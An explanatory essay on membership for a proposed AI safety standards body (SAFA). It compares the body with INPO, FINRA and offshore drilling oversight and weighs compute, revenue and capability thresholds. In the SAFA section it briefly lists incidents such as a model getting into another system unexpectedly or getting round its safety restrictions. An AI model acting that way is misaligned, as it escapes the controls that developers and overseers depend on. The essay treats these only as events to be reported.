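# Who should belong to an AI industry peer-review body, and what to do about developers that stay out

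## What is the proposed body, and why does it matter who belongs to it?

An AI industry peer-review body would be an organisation, funded by AI developers, that sends experts, often employees of a rival, to examine each member's safety practices against shared criteria. The American nuclear industry has had such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since 1979. AI developers have none, though several people have proposed one or something close to it. In September 2026 the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, rather than on INPO.

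The proposal responds to the complaint that nobody outside the leading AI companies can reliably judge whether their safety and security claims are accurate (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders lack assurance, meaning justified confidence that the claims are true. Each frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the current limit of capability, tests its models under its own rulebook. Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, as Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* points out.

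A review body could directly provide information only about its members, the developers that have agreed to be reviewed and to accept whatever consequences the body can impose. A holdout is a developer whose models pose the same risks but that nobody reviews, whether because it refused to join, failed to get in or was beyond the body's reach.

### One INPO evaluation, from start to finish

American nuclear power companies founded INPO within months of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where plant operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water and part of the reactor core melted. Every company that runs a nuclear power station in the United States now belongs. INPO sends a team to each station about every two years. The details have changed over the decades, but a visit goes roughly as follows.

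Some weeks before the visit, the team reviews the plant's records of unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses to workers, along with the last team's findings. Evaluators also watch control-room crews handle staged emergencies in the plant's simulator. Then about twenty people visit the plant for around two weeks. Some are INPO's permanent staff, and the others are managers and engineers on loan from other utilities, so a maintenance supervisor from one company may spend the visit watching another company's maintenance crews.

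The evaluators mostly watch people work. They judge what they see against performance objectives and criteria that INPO wrote, which cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training and management. INPO sets these above the legal minimum, so a plant can comply with every federal regulation and still do poorly. If an evaluator sees a technician skip a step in a procedure, the evaluator writes it down and discusses it with a counterpart on the plant's staff, who can correct the facts. The team then looks for patterns, because a dozen skipped steps across several departments, unlike a single slip, suggest that supervisors have stopped checking. Such a pattern becomes an "area for improvement". The plant has to respond with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked.

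At the end, the team's leaders go through the findings with the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (in serious trouble).

Very few people see that number. The utility does, as does the industry's mutual insurer, which considers it when setting premiums. The other chief executives learn it at an annual meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes INPO's president showing a roomful of them how each company had done. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read the evaluation reports but do not publish them. The public sees neither the reports nor the ratings.

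INPO keeps the results confidential because a shift manager will talk more freely to someone who does the same job in another state than to an inspector whose notes may end up in an enforcement case or a newspaper. The drawback is that the public has to take the system on trust. That is tolerable in nuclear power, partly because the NRC inspects the same plants, publishes its own findings and can shut a reactor down, and partly because every American plant belongs to the system. AI today has no comparable regulator and no peer-review system that includes every developer.

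### Peer review, audit and self-regulation

People who propose a body for AI tend to mix INPO's method with two others, and the differences bear on who has to belong.

In a third-party audit, the examiner comes from an organisation that neither competes with the firm nor answers to it, and produces a result for people outside the firm to use. An accountant, for example, signs an opinion on a company's books so that investors can rely on them without inspecting them. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains, and find that it is examined less rigorously than any of them. Audits have familiar weaknesses. The audited firm usually pays the auditor, and an outsider may understand the work less well than a rival's engineer would.

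A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its industry and punishes the firms that break them, sometimes with a government regulator above it. FINRA, for example, examines and fines brokers and can expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

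One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. INPO, for example, both writes standards and visits plants. But absent firms undermine some of these jobs more than others. A peer reviewer who finds a bad habit at one plant does some good there even if other plants refuse review. The soundness of one firm's audit doesn't depend on whether other firms are audited. A self-regulator is in a weaker position, because its power over a firm depends on how much the firm would lose by leaving. If a company can leave and go on selling as before, it has little reason to accept a burdensome ruling.

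### The proposals so far

Academic work came first, in January 2025, when Simpson, Ortega and Trager looked to nuclear power and aviation for arrangements that AI developers might copy. The aviation arrangement relies more on shared information and less on visits than INPO does, and it includes the government from the beginning. American airlines, aircraft manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration pool their data on incidents and near misses and work out the fixes together.

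Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought the idea into the industry in July 2026 in a proposal posted on X. (He ran Google's AI work until August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes the proposal as a call for a US-backed standards body, which could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation comparable to FINRA. That summary covers legal form but gives no rule for who would have to join.

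The nearest thing to a membership rule is a phrase Hassabis used on 12 September, when he referred back to "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI". "Industry-wide" would include everyone who builds AI, but "frontier" would include only the companies at the leading edge. A developer that is six months behind the leaders, or based outside the United States, could read the phrase as either including or excluding it.

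Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped develop a plan within the American government for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by the American technology outlet The Information. 李 says the order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and the chip company Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly objected. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the same reporting and says the draft did not win enough support within the administration. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

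This partly explains why SAFA's founders are these three companies, which were already in the conversation. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone first asked which developers a safety body should cover and then invited them.

### SAFA: what it would do and where it stands

OpenAI said on the record on 15 September 2026 that the three companies are working together, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nearly all the details come from one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published on 24 September and based on unnamed people familiar with the plans. The fuller accounts by 李, Stan and others relay that article, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence. Stan adds that her own outlet had not independently verified The Information's report.

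On those accounts, SAFA would do four things:

- It would support testing of models by outside organisations before release.
- It would set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Dünya gives as examples a model that gets into another system unexpectedly, or gets round its safety restrictions; the rules would fix which events count as serious and what a company then has to share.
- It would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made in public.
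- It would accredit auditors, with requirements for their expertise, technical capacity and security, so that a company could no longer say "independently tested" and leave it there.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, but 李 reports that some of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up. They would like to add to CAISI's tests, though how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work is still open. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Membership is also undecided, though Meta and many open-source model developers are not expected to fall under the first round of evaluations.

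None of the four functions is peer review in INPO's sense. No account describes Google's engineers spending two weeks at Anthropic to observe how people there decide to release a model. As reported, SAFA would write standards and accredit third-party auditors. It takes the label of self-regulation from FINRA but lacks the federal oversight and legally required membership that give FINRA its power. The Information's sources describe a body with no government oversight. It might still become a peer-review body, particularly if it does its own testing. For now, its resemblance to INPO is in who pays and who writes the criteria.

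The people under discussion for the body's senior posts suggest that its founders want standing in both American parties. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The body would need to explain Christiano's board seat, because it is meant to set standards for OpenAI. It is unclear how firm the list is. ETV Bharat reports that the companies are already approaching Krishnan about the chief executive's job, but 李 cautions that some people on the list had not yet been formally approached.

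Rivals who agree on how to make their products also run a legal risk. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver before they could coordinate on pace. A body open to any developer that meets its criteria ought to be easier to defend against such a charge than one limited to three companies. This gives the founders one practical reason to care about membership, apart from safety.

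The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December 2026 there is no reliable report that they have, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may well choose those auditors before SAFA exists to judge who is qualified. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access. Congress has not acted on this proposal, much of which overlaps with what SAFA would do by consent.

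### Whom the criteria fit, and what a clean review is worth

INPO had the advantage that its members all run the same general kind of machine for the same purpose, so a criterion about control-room discipline makes sense at every plant. AI developers are much less alike. The three founders of SAFA mainly sell access to closed models, whose weights (the trained parameters) stay with the developer. Customers use these models through a service, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to run and change. It has no customer to cut off, and a criterion about monitoring users would not apply to it. A compute provider, which rents out or supplies chips and data centres, may train no models and still have more influence than any reviewer over who gets to build one.

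A developer's size also matters. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture" in an Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. He was writing about legislation, but the same reasoning applies to a private body's dues and inspections. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks of their own, especially when people can download them and strip out the safeguards. Both points can be true, in which case some of the developers least able to afford review may be ones that outsiders have good reason to want reviewed.

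Who belongs to SAFA matters because SAFA itself would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports worry within the industry that this could become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers in particular could find it hard to take part in writing the standards. That could happen even if the founders meant well, because people who write criteria start from the practices they know.

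Suppose that problem is solved, and SAFA reviews its three founding companies and finds nothing wrong. How much a member of the public learns from this about her own safety depends on coverage, the share of the relevant risk (not the share of companies) that comes from developers under review. If the three account for nearly all the danger, three clean reviews are most of what she needs. She learns much less if someone planning a cyberattack can turn to a fourth developer with weaker safeguards, because an attacker looks for the weakest safeguards available. She also can't treat the members as a sample of all developers, because companies that volunteer for inspection are likely to be the ones that expect to pass.

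Amodei has long held the more hopeful view that good practices spread even to companies that never agreed to them, a process he calls the "Race to the Top." He tells new Anthropic recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. If he is right, a review body would also do some good among holdouts, since they would copy its members to compete for staff and customers. The evidence is his own account of his company's influence, and a company can copy a practice without letting anyone check it. In the same November essay, he asked Congress for legislation because, as Ya Libnan quotes him, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

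## How did other industries bring every firm in?

Amodei's view that only a law can bring in everyone has one large exception. No law requires American utilities to join INPO, but every organisation with legal authority to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged since 1979, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Brokerage fits Amodei's view better. For almost twenty years, brokers could choose between the industry's self-regulator and direct government supervision, until Congress required them to join the self-regulator in 1983. Offshore drilling falls in between, with a voluntary safety body and compulsory safety audits.

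### Why every nuclear utility joined INPO

There were never many utilities to recruit. INPO had 27 members in 2007 and says it now has 22. The members' chief executives can all meet in one room, where the others would notice if one were absent.

The utilities also ran much the same equipment. Nearly all American power reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, so a fault at one plant is often a warning to the rest. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling before they worked out what was wrong. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crews at Three Mile Island. Sharing such lessons did the utilities little commercial harm, because most sold electricity to captive customers in their own territories. Some had begun to compete by 2007,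 but INPO reported that they still wanted to share safety information.

Fear of another accident also did much to bring every nuclear utility into INPO. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes how bad the industry's safety practices were before Three Mile Island and how INPO helped to change them. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when another at any one of them could turn the public against them all. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said much the same in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*: "we sink or swim together". He described INPO as far more serious than any other organisation he dealt with. Chief executives must attend its meeting on plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to explain themselves to the others.

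How voluntary this was is debatable. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) describes the utilities as acting without federal direction. INPO's *Member Services* describes INPO's formal establishment in December 1979 as a response to the Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the accident. On either account, the utilities were organising themselves while the federal government was deciding what to do about them, and the NRC could already close their plants.

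Membership is also demanding. Members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have, and in 2006 they lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. If a member refuses to fix problems found in an evaluation, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can ultimately suspend the company. INPO has never had to suspend a member, and says that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. So a utility is legally free to leave, but would find it hard to keep running a reactor.

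The results look good, but they are hard to attribute to INPO. According to INPO, the typical American plant ran at 63 per cent of its capacity in the early 1980s and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at above 91 per cent and most had no such shutdowns. Because every utility joined, there are no non-member plants to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own oversight over the same period. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. That is better evidence than the trend alone, though it still relies on a guess about what would have happened without INPO.

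### Peach Bottom

INPO's evaluators knew that Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, was in trouble more than two years before it was shut down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating, and Pate told the company's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The next evaluation, in October 1986, raised the rating to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its control-room crews more professional, and who had first raised the problem with the company's managers. In later interviews with the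 company, employees described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Philadelphia Electric's membership gave INPO access to the plant, and INPO diagnosed the problem correctly. But three evaluations and a series of letters didn't change how the company ran the plant. Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews. It agreed when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

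The NRC could keep the reactors shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives and told them not to expect a restart soon. In written answers the following year, Zech said that when a plant shuts down for safety reasons, the NRC decides which corrections the owner must make before the plant can restart.

INPO did increase its own pressure. Pate addressed his January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. He blamed senior management for the culture at the plant and asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. The company's chief executive and president both left that year, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this, because by then the company had two idle reactors and the NRC had rejected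 its account of the problem. But INPO had been giving much the same diagnosis since 1984, and the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant.

### Associates, suppliers and foreign operators

Companies with legal authority to build or run a nuclear plant are members of INPO, which evaluates their plants and the corporate offices that support them. Utilities that own a share of a plant without operating it are associate members. Firms that design reactors, supply fuel or do engineering work can become supplier participants, who exchange experience with the members and learn how their products perform in use. There were 18 supplier participants in 2007, and WANO's *Atlanta Centre* now gives the number as more than 25. Utilities abroad had a separate class, with participants from 12 countries or provinces in 2007.

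The rest of the world came in only after another accident, the explosion at Chernobyl. Three years later, in May 1989, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to WANO, its 118 members now include every operator of a commercial nuclear plant. It works through regional centres, each with its own governing board, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. WANO is a membership association with no regulatory powers, which presumably made it easier for Soviet and American operators to join the same body.

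The regional structure has also helped WANO hold together. When Russia invaded Ukraine, several utilities stayed in the association by moving from the Moscow centre to the Paris one. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, describes the move in an interview (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) and adds that another centre is being set up in Shanghai. But WANO's wider membership has come with less intensive oversight. INPO monitors its plants' data continuously, and Place says it has been helping WANO adopt something similar only in the last few years.

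### The brokers who could choose their supervisor

In 1938 Congress allowed American brokers to form associations that would police their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They formed one, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007. Nobody had to join, but the law let the NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that wanted a share in selling new stock issues more or less had to belong. Firms that sold mutual funds or property partnerships to households had less use for those discounts, and some stayed out.

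In 1964 Congress had the SEC itself supervise securities firms that had declined to join the industry's association, under a programme known as SECO, for "SEC only". The SEC wrote rules of conduct for these firms, set qualifying examinations for their staff, charged them fees and sent its own inspectors. Firms that stayed out of the association were therefore still reviewed.

The programme required the SEC to maintain a second rulebook and a second corps of inspectors for firms that the NASD was already equipped to supervise. Congress abolished the programme in June 1983. In its annual report for that year, the SEC described the law as a joint effort with the NASD. Both benefited, because the SEC had less work and the NASD gained dues-paying members.

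The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the number of registered brokers and dealers grew by 64 per cent between 1980 and 1984, while the SEC's staff for overseeing self-regulators shrank by 9 per cent. This helps to explain why the SEC wanted to get rid of SECO, but it also means that the NASD took on more firms while fewer SEC staff were overseeing it. Congress had given the SEC new sanctions to use against self-regulators in the 1970s, but the GAO found that the SEC generally preferred to negotiate.

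The US securities industry made membership compulsory by tying it to registration. The US Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* (2020) makes it an offence for most firms to trade securities across state lines without registering with the SEC. Registration generally doesn't take effect until the firm has joined a self-regulatory organisation. The NASD, one such organisation, therefore didn't have to persuade reluctant firms to join, because they couldn't open for business without membership.

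Some firms still stayed out after Congress required membership in 1983. The SEC had exempted certain stock exchange members from joining the association, intending the exemption for floor traders who did little business elsewhere. Decades later, electronic trading firms that dealt in large volumes across many markets were relying on the same exemption. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) replaced it with narrower ones.

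Compulsory membership is now a standard part of the model behind proposals for a FINRA for AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists it as a key feature of such bodies, along with industry funding and a government agency that can veto their actions. Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. A milder rule, modeled on SECO, would let a developer decline to join if it accepted equivalent supervision from the government. The government would have to fund and staff that supervision, and the SEC was glad to give up that job under SECO.

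### Offshore drilling: a voluntary body and compulsory audits

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010 killed eleven people and left a BP well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The federal government then suspended deepwater drilling for every company, including those that had done nothing wrong. The oil industry did not create a body like INPO soon afterwards, which suggests that a shared penalty is not enough to produce one.

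The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill invited two officials from INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body, to a meeting in August 2010. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that the commission might recommend a similar body for oil. He said it would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. In its final report, the commission urged the industry to keep the new body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and lobbying group. The Institute nevertheless founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. Operators, drilling contractors and service companies could join, but membership was voluntary.

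The government required audits through its own rules. A rule of October 2010 made every operator in federal waters maintain a safety and environmental management system, a written programme covering tasks such as identifying hazards, controlling changes to equipment and preparing for emergencies. Operators had to have the system audited within two years and at least every three years after that. A second rule, in 2013, required independent auditors from accredited firms to lead the audits, and the Center became an accreditor of those firms. An operator that has never joined the Center must still undergo an audit, usually by people the Center has vetted, and send the results to the regulator.

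This closes the worst gap that a voluntary body leaves, since a company can't escape examination by staying away. But it doesn't do everything INPO does. An auditor checks whether a company's management system meets the rule, but rival chief executives don't then meet to ask the company's head why its rigs compare badly with theirs. Non-members also don't have to share what they learn with the other companies. And the rule applies to well operators, although contractors do much of the work. BP, for example, was drilling from a rig owned by Transocean. Operators have to check their contractors' safety practices, but the contractors don't need to be audited.

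This arrangement is the closest of the three to the plan for SAFA, except that no federal rule requires an AI developer to hire an accredited auditor.

### The reactor start-ups of 2026

New companies are now testing whether INPO can still bring everyone in. Dozens of firms, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactors, and most have never built a reactor. In April 2026 Camacho asked the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors whether they would join INPO. Only one, Natura Resources, was even in INPO's programme for suppliers.

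Oklo said it hoped to enter the supplier programme as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy made no commitment but said joining was possible. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't reply. Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was "too early for us to fully commit" while nobody knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that fitting INPO's model to small reactors needed careful thought. He said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime, which is a much weaker commitment than letting INPO check whether it follows them.

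Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, attributed the reluctance to money. He told Camacho that a business questions any expense that doesn't contribute directly to its profits, and that newcomers haven't seen for themselves that INPO's methods keep plants running. Gallier's interview with Place suggests another obstacle. The start-ups have more to keep secret than the old utilities did, because they compete with one another and want to protect their designs, so INPO has had to negotiate non-disclosure agreements before some of them will talk to it.

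Place's main reply is the old shared-fate argument that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, creates problems for the whole industry. INPO has also tried to make itself easier to join. It has set up an advisory committee through which newcomers can influence how it works, and it is adapting its accreditation of training programmes. By April it had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven companies outside the supplier programme and begun talks with five more. Place conceded that the few it hadn't spoken to included some in the pilot programme.

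INPO has one legal way to put pressure on firms. A company seeking an NRC licence by either of the two established routes must meet a federal rule on training, and INPO's *New Nuclear* describes accreditation through its training academy as the only independent way to meet the rule that the NRC recognises. But firms in the pilot programme can run their first reactors on an authorisation from the Department of Energy instead, and Place told Gallier that INPO hadn't decided what role it would play there.

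INPO's one newcomer since April is TerraPower, which it accepted on 21 July as its first operating member from among the advanced-reactor companies, according to Nuclear News. This is encouraging for INPO but is weak evidence that the reluctant firms will join. TerraPower was already in the supplier programme, was never in the pilot, and had received an NRC construction permit in March for a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming. Since 1979, every holder of such a permit has joined INPO. As of early December, there is no public report that any of the nine pilot companies has become an operating member.

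Some reactors are already running. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five new designs had gone critical, meaning they had sustained a chain reaction, since June. Judging by Marlin's *Second round of Launch Pad selections includes eight newcomers* (2026), a news summary on a forum for nuclear workers, at least four appear to have been "zero-power" tests, which produce almost no heat. Such tests are far less dangerous than a commercial plant at full power, so INPO still has some time.

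The NRC, however, is preparing to inspect less. The head of the industry's trade association expects the NRC's changes to cut routine inspections by 40 per cent, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). In a paper, NRC staff present the changes partly as a response to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's examinations are "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does. That defence is reasonable for plants that INPO examines, but it doesn't cover a start-up that has stayed out of INPO.

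### Which of these conditions AI shares

AI has few frontier developers, and, as in nuclear power, they know more about their technology than the government does. Thomas gives this as a main argument for a self-regulatory body, since insiders can write rules faster and with more expertise than an agency can.

AI developers can also suffer, to some degree, for what happens at a rival. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. But the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and nothing so far has threatened the whole industry as Three Mile Island threatened nuclear power. An accident at one laboratory might also send its customers to another, a gain that utilities with captive customers could not expect.

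Several other conditions are missing:

- AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and they guard their methods as the reactor start-ups guard their designs. The utilities that founded INPO mostly didn't compete.
- The developers don't run one kind of machine, as the split between closed and open-weight models shows.
- No licence marks out who ought to belong. INPO can list every company with permission to build or run a reactor, and the SEC can list every registered broker.
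- No American regulator has a standing power to stop a developer as the NRC stopped Philadelphia Electric. Even Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, who think that voluntary bodies can do useful work in AI, address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.
- No counterpart to WANO reaches developers abroad. Nuclear operators founded theirs a decade after INPO and only after a second disaster, and a foreign reactor can't be downloaded.

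## Which developers are large or capable enough to be members?

No licence identifies which AI developers should belong to a review body, so the body has to set its own criteria. Lawmakers deciding which developers to regulate have mostly used the computing power that goes into a model and the revenue of the company that trains it. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's existing safety association, instead asks applicants what their models can do and how they have handled safety so far.

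### Training compute

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the first of three state laws on frontier AI. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same threshold, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced in Congress.

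Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters it uses by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model that uses a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. The developer has exact records, and a cloud company that rented out the chips could make a fair estimate from its own, but the public can only guess.

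A compute threshold has the advantage that developers know before training starts whether they will cross it. But compute measures effort and only loosely tracks danger. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation uses 10²⁶ in its plan for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, but concedes that better algorithms may let models match today's frontier with less computing. The state laws also don't count the computing a model uses to answer a question, although a model often does better on a hard problem when it works for longer. And as chips get cheaper, the threshold will also cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier.

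Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the official in charge raise the threshold but never lower it, and King objects that the official should be able to do both.

New York's legislators at first tried to cover developers that use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation can pass on much of the original model's ability at a fraction of the cost. An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that first passed limited this rule to distilled models with more than $5 million in compute costs. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)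 Act*, has no such rule.

The loss is smaller than it looks, because the version that first passed applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A firm whose only training was a $6 million distillation of a rival's model would have been exempt anyway.

### Revenue

The California, New York and Illinois laws all put their heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally used a threshold of $100 million in compute spending, but an amendment replaced it with the revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois then copied the other two states' thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

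An auditor or a tax office can check revenue easily, even if a private company doesn't publish its accounts. Revenue is also a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A revenue test alone would include banks and supermarkets, so the laws apply it only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold.

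Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a start-up can train a frontier model on its investors' money long before it sells anything. The revenue test is also slow. A company that begins selling in January 2027 and takes in $600 million by June will not count as large until January 2028.

ARI would instead use spending, covering any frontier-model developer that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending. According to King, a developer counts as "large" under the bill if its revenue exceeds $50 million and it has spent $1 billion or more on development in three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

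King objects to requiring both conditions, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion and escape the top tier if it had nothing to sell yet. He would require only one. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly takes that approach to models, covering any that used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

### Measured capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. King suggests that a model should count as frontier if it scores high enough on any of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department, however little computing it took to train. ARI wants the regulator to move to a capability definition eventually, and SAFA may start with one. 李 reports that Meta and the open-source developers are not expected in the first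 round but could still come under SAFA's standards if their models reached the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum's capability definition for membership, given in *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This threshold rises as the field advances, so nobody has to revise it. But a model falls below it once a better one has been in wide use for a year, even though the older model is no less dangerous than before. A review body would do better to set its threshold at a fixed level of dangerous ability.

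Capability is also the hardest of these criteria to check. Anyone who pays for access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, but testing whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks takes specialists. A model may also score low because its safeguards make it refuse, so the score is a poor guide to what it could do without them. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders can't test it, so the body would need access to the model to find out whether the developer is capable enough for the body's right of access to apply.

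The result also comes late, because nobody can measure a model before it exists. California will have to weigh these problems, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### Admission by existing members

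The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is the closest thing AI has to an industry safety body with entry requirements. Its members pay fees and have representatives on its board. Its *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating those risks, and prove that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside research and evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. Amazon and Meta, which joined after the four founders, had to show a record of building safeguards into their development.

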